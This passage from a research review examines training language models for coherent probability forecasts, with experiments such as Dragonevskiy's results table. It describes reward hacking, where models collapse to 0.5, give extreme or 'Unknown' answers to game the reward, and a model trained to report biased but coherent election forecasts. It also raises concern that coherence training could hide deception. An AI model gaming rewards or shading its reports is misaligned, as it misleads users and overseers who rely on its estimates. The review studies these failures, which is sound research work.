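Lee and colleagues propose combining coherence with outcomes. They worry that a model trained on outcomes alone can earn high rewards by moving its forecasts toward 0 or 1 without good reasons. They suggest also asking the model about related events. If the main question is who will win a presidential election, the model might also forecast who will lead the polls in October. Since the related events have outcomes of their own, a model could not earn the full reward with forecasts that are consistent with each other but wrong. They also suggest having another model judge the quality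 of the forecaster's reasoning. They have not tested these proposals.

Matta, Naphade and Zou tested a reward based on coherence in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, penalizes a model when a bettor could make a Dutch book against its answers, using four kinds of logical relation. They compared it with training on the Brier score, which requires correct answers as labels. On CoherenceBench, their set of tests for confidence estimates, the penalty produced more coherent answers than Brier training did, on the kinds of questions used in training and on others. This shows that a designer who wants coherence should reward it directly, but not that the resulting answers are more accurate.

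To measure both, Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on facts with known answers. In some runs he added a penalty equal to the guaranteed profit from two kinds of bet. One kind used a statement and its negation, and the other used the same statement posed as a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question. In a second experiment, he also penalized the squared error on statements whose truth he knew. He tested every model on statements it had not trained on and on questions that required a short chain of reasoning.

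| Training | Profit on negation (median) | Profit across formats (mean) | Facts correct | Chains correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% | 73% |
| First experiment: facts only | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86% | 95% |
| First experiment: facts and betting penalty | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Second experiment: facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Second experiment: facts, betting penalty and squared error | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |
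| Facts and squared error, no betting penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 | – | – |

In the first experiment, the penalty nearly eliminated incoherence on negation, but half the runs lost accuracy as they became coherent. Dragonevskiy found that the model in these runs either answered close to 0.5 for every statement or gave extreme answers that were consistent with each other but bore little relation to the facts. This collapse was not inevitable, since one of the four runs became coherent and stayed about as accurate as the models trained only on facts.

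Adding the squared error made training more reliable, and eight of ten runs met his standard for stability. He also compared versions of each model from several points during training and kept the one with the best combination of accuracy and coherence, so the squared error may not be the only reason for the improvement. The difference in factual accuracy, 85 percent against 83, was smaller than the variation between runs. Coherence came with little or no loss of accuracy in these runs, but no clear gain either.

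The last row of the table shows what the betting penalty contributed. Training on squared error alone improved coherence on negation, since the model learned directly that a false statement has a true negation, but it had no effect on agreement between formats.

The training also carried over to some relations that the penalty did not cover, such as the rule that if one mountain is higher than a second and the second is higher than a third, the first is higher than the third. Training on facts alone raised the guaranteed profit on chains like this from 0.004 to 0.020, while the full method reduced it to 0.0015. In a test on another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, Dragonevskiy replaced the trained phrase "it is not the case that" with "it is false that". The profit rose from almost nothing to 0.005, still far below the 0.126 of a model trained only on facts. The method transferred better than the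 ArbitrageForecaster did, but Dragonevskiy's test statements came from the same few templates as his training statements, and he has not tested the method on ordinary prose.

The balance between the penalties also needs adjusting for each model. With the same settings, one of four runs on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen collapsed to 51 percent accuracy on facts. Four more runs, with either a weaker betting penalty or a stronger squared-error penalty, did not collapse.

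### What a perfect score allows

The collapsed runs are an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines optimize for it. Paleka and colleagues warn that this could happen to consistency checks. Before a model is trained for consistency, its consistency and accuracy may go together because both depend on knowledge. Training can then make the model more consistent in easier ways than by improving its knowledge.

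A model can pass some tests of coherence by being extremely confident. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters two-step questions, then asked only the second step and supplied the answer to the first. They expected the model to be at least as confident about the easier question. When they asked it to state its confidence, it broke this rule only 4.9 percent of the time, because it was nearly certain of almost everything. But it was equally certain of incompatible answers. When the researchers sampled 16 answers to a question and added up the stated confidence in each distinct answer, the total differed from 1 by 5.06 on average.

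They also measured confidence by how often the 16 sampled answers agreed. This tracked correctness much better, and by this measure the model broke the rule 31 percent of the time. But some of these cases may not be incoherent. Suppose one question asks for the capital of the country where a singer was born. The model gives a 90 percent probability that she was born in France, so it answers Paris with 90 percent confidence. She was actually born in Burkina Faso, and when a second question asks for the capital of Burkina Faso, the model answers with only 60 percent confidence. The tester knows that the two questions have the same answer, but by the model's estimate they probably have different ones.

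In his own measurements, Dragonevskiy found the same problem with extreme confidence. Before any training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a median guaranteed profit of 0.0001 within a single format, so it looked almost perfectly coherent. Most of its answers were close to 0 or 1. But when asked in two formats whether one mountain was higher than another, it often gave confident but opposite answers.

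A model can also pass a coherence test by avoiding commitment. Mohammad and Hasan, in *Coherence Under Commitment*, note that a model that never accepts or rejects a statement cannot contradict itself about the statement's negation. They propose measuring both consistency and how strongly a model commits to a statement or its negation. A similar problem affects rewards based on outcomes. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded their model for the Brier score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 percent of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4 percent. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed rewards for confidence reduced accuracy, mainly on harder questions.

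A model can also give definite answers that are false and still pass every check. Dragonevskiy's example is a coherent believer in a flat earth, whom no bettor can exploit by logic alone. But in a model that has already learned a great deal, true answers may fit together better than false ones. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops this idea, using "coherence" to mean how well a model's responses in different contexts predict one another. In its preliminary experiments, this kind of coherence was a better guide to truthfulness than a language model acting as judge. The argument depends on what the model has learned, because false answers may fit together just as well if the training text contains a popular misconception and all its usual supporting claims.

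Dishonest answers can be coherent. In the earlier three-world example, suppose a model's best estimates are 0.3 that A wins, 0.4 that B wins and 0.3 that neither does, but its developer has trained it to favor A's candidate. It reports 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". These probabilities are coherent, but by the model's own estimates, the false report worsens its expected total Brier score by 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.14. Scoring many such reports against outcomes would therefore reveal a bias that consistency checks would never detect.

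Training for coherence might make this kind of deception harder to catch, since questioners often expose a false story by finding contradictions in it. Paleka and colleagues suggest such training only if researchers first weigh how it could help or harm safety. A model could also make coherent choices, and so pass Afriat's test, while pursuing a harmful goal.

### Questions chosen to cause failures

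If a model can learn to satisfy a fixed set of checks, the tester can make the checks less predictable. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing several checks at random for each question. A constant answer of 0.5 would then soon fail a conditional check. They also suggest training a second model to write checks that the forecaster is likely to fail.

Dragonevskiy tested a simple version of this by giving a small network, the trader, four genuine pairs of related statements and four decoys that only looked related. The trader saw the model's prices and surface features such as shared words, but wasn't told which pairs were genuine. It learned to put about 75 percent of its stakes on the genuine pairs, up from about half. The model trained against it became as coherent as those trained with exact penalties and got 84 percent of the facts right, though its accuracy on chains of reasoning was lower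 and varied widely between runs.

The other 25 percent of the stakes did no damage, because Dragonevskiy knew which pairs were decoys and set the guaranteed profit on those bets to zero. Nobody knows which pairs of ordinary questions are decoys. A second model that searches for failures will also find faulty questions that lack the intended logical relation. Training that penalizes every failure would then teach the forecaster to give matching answers to questions that should have different ones.
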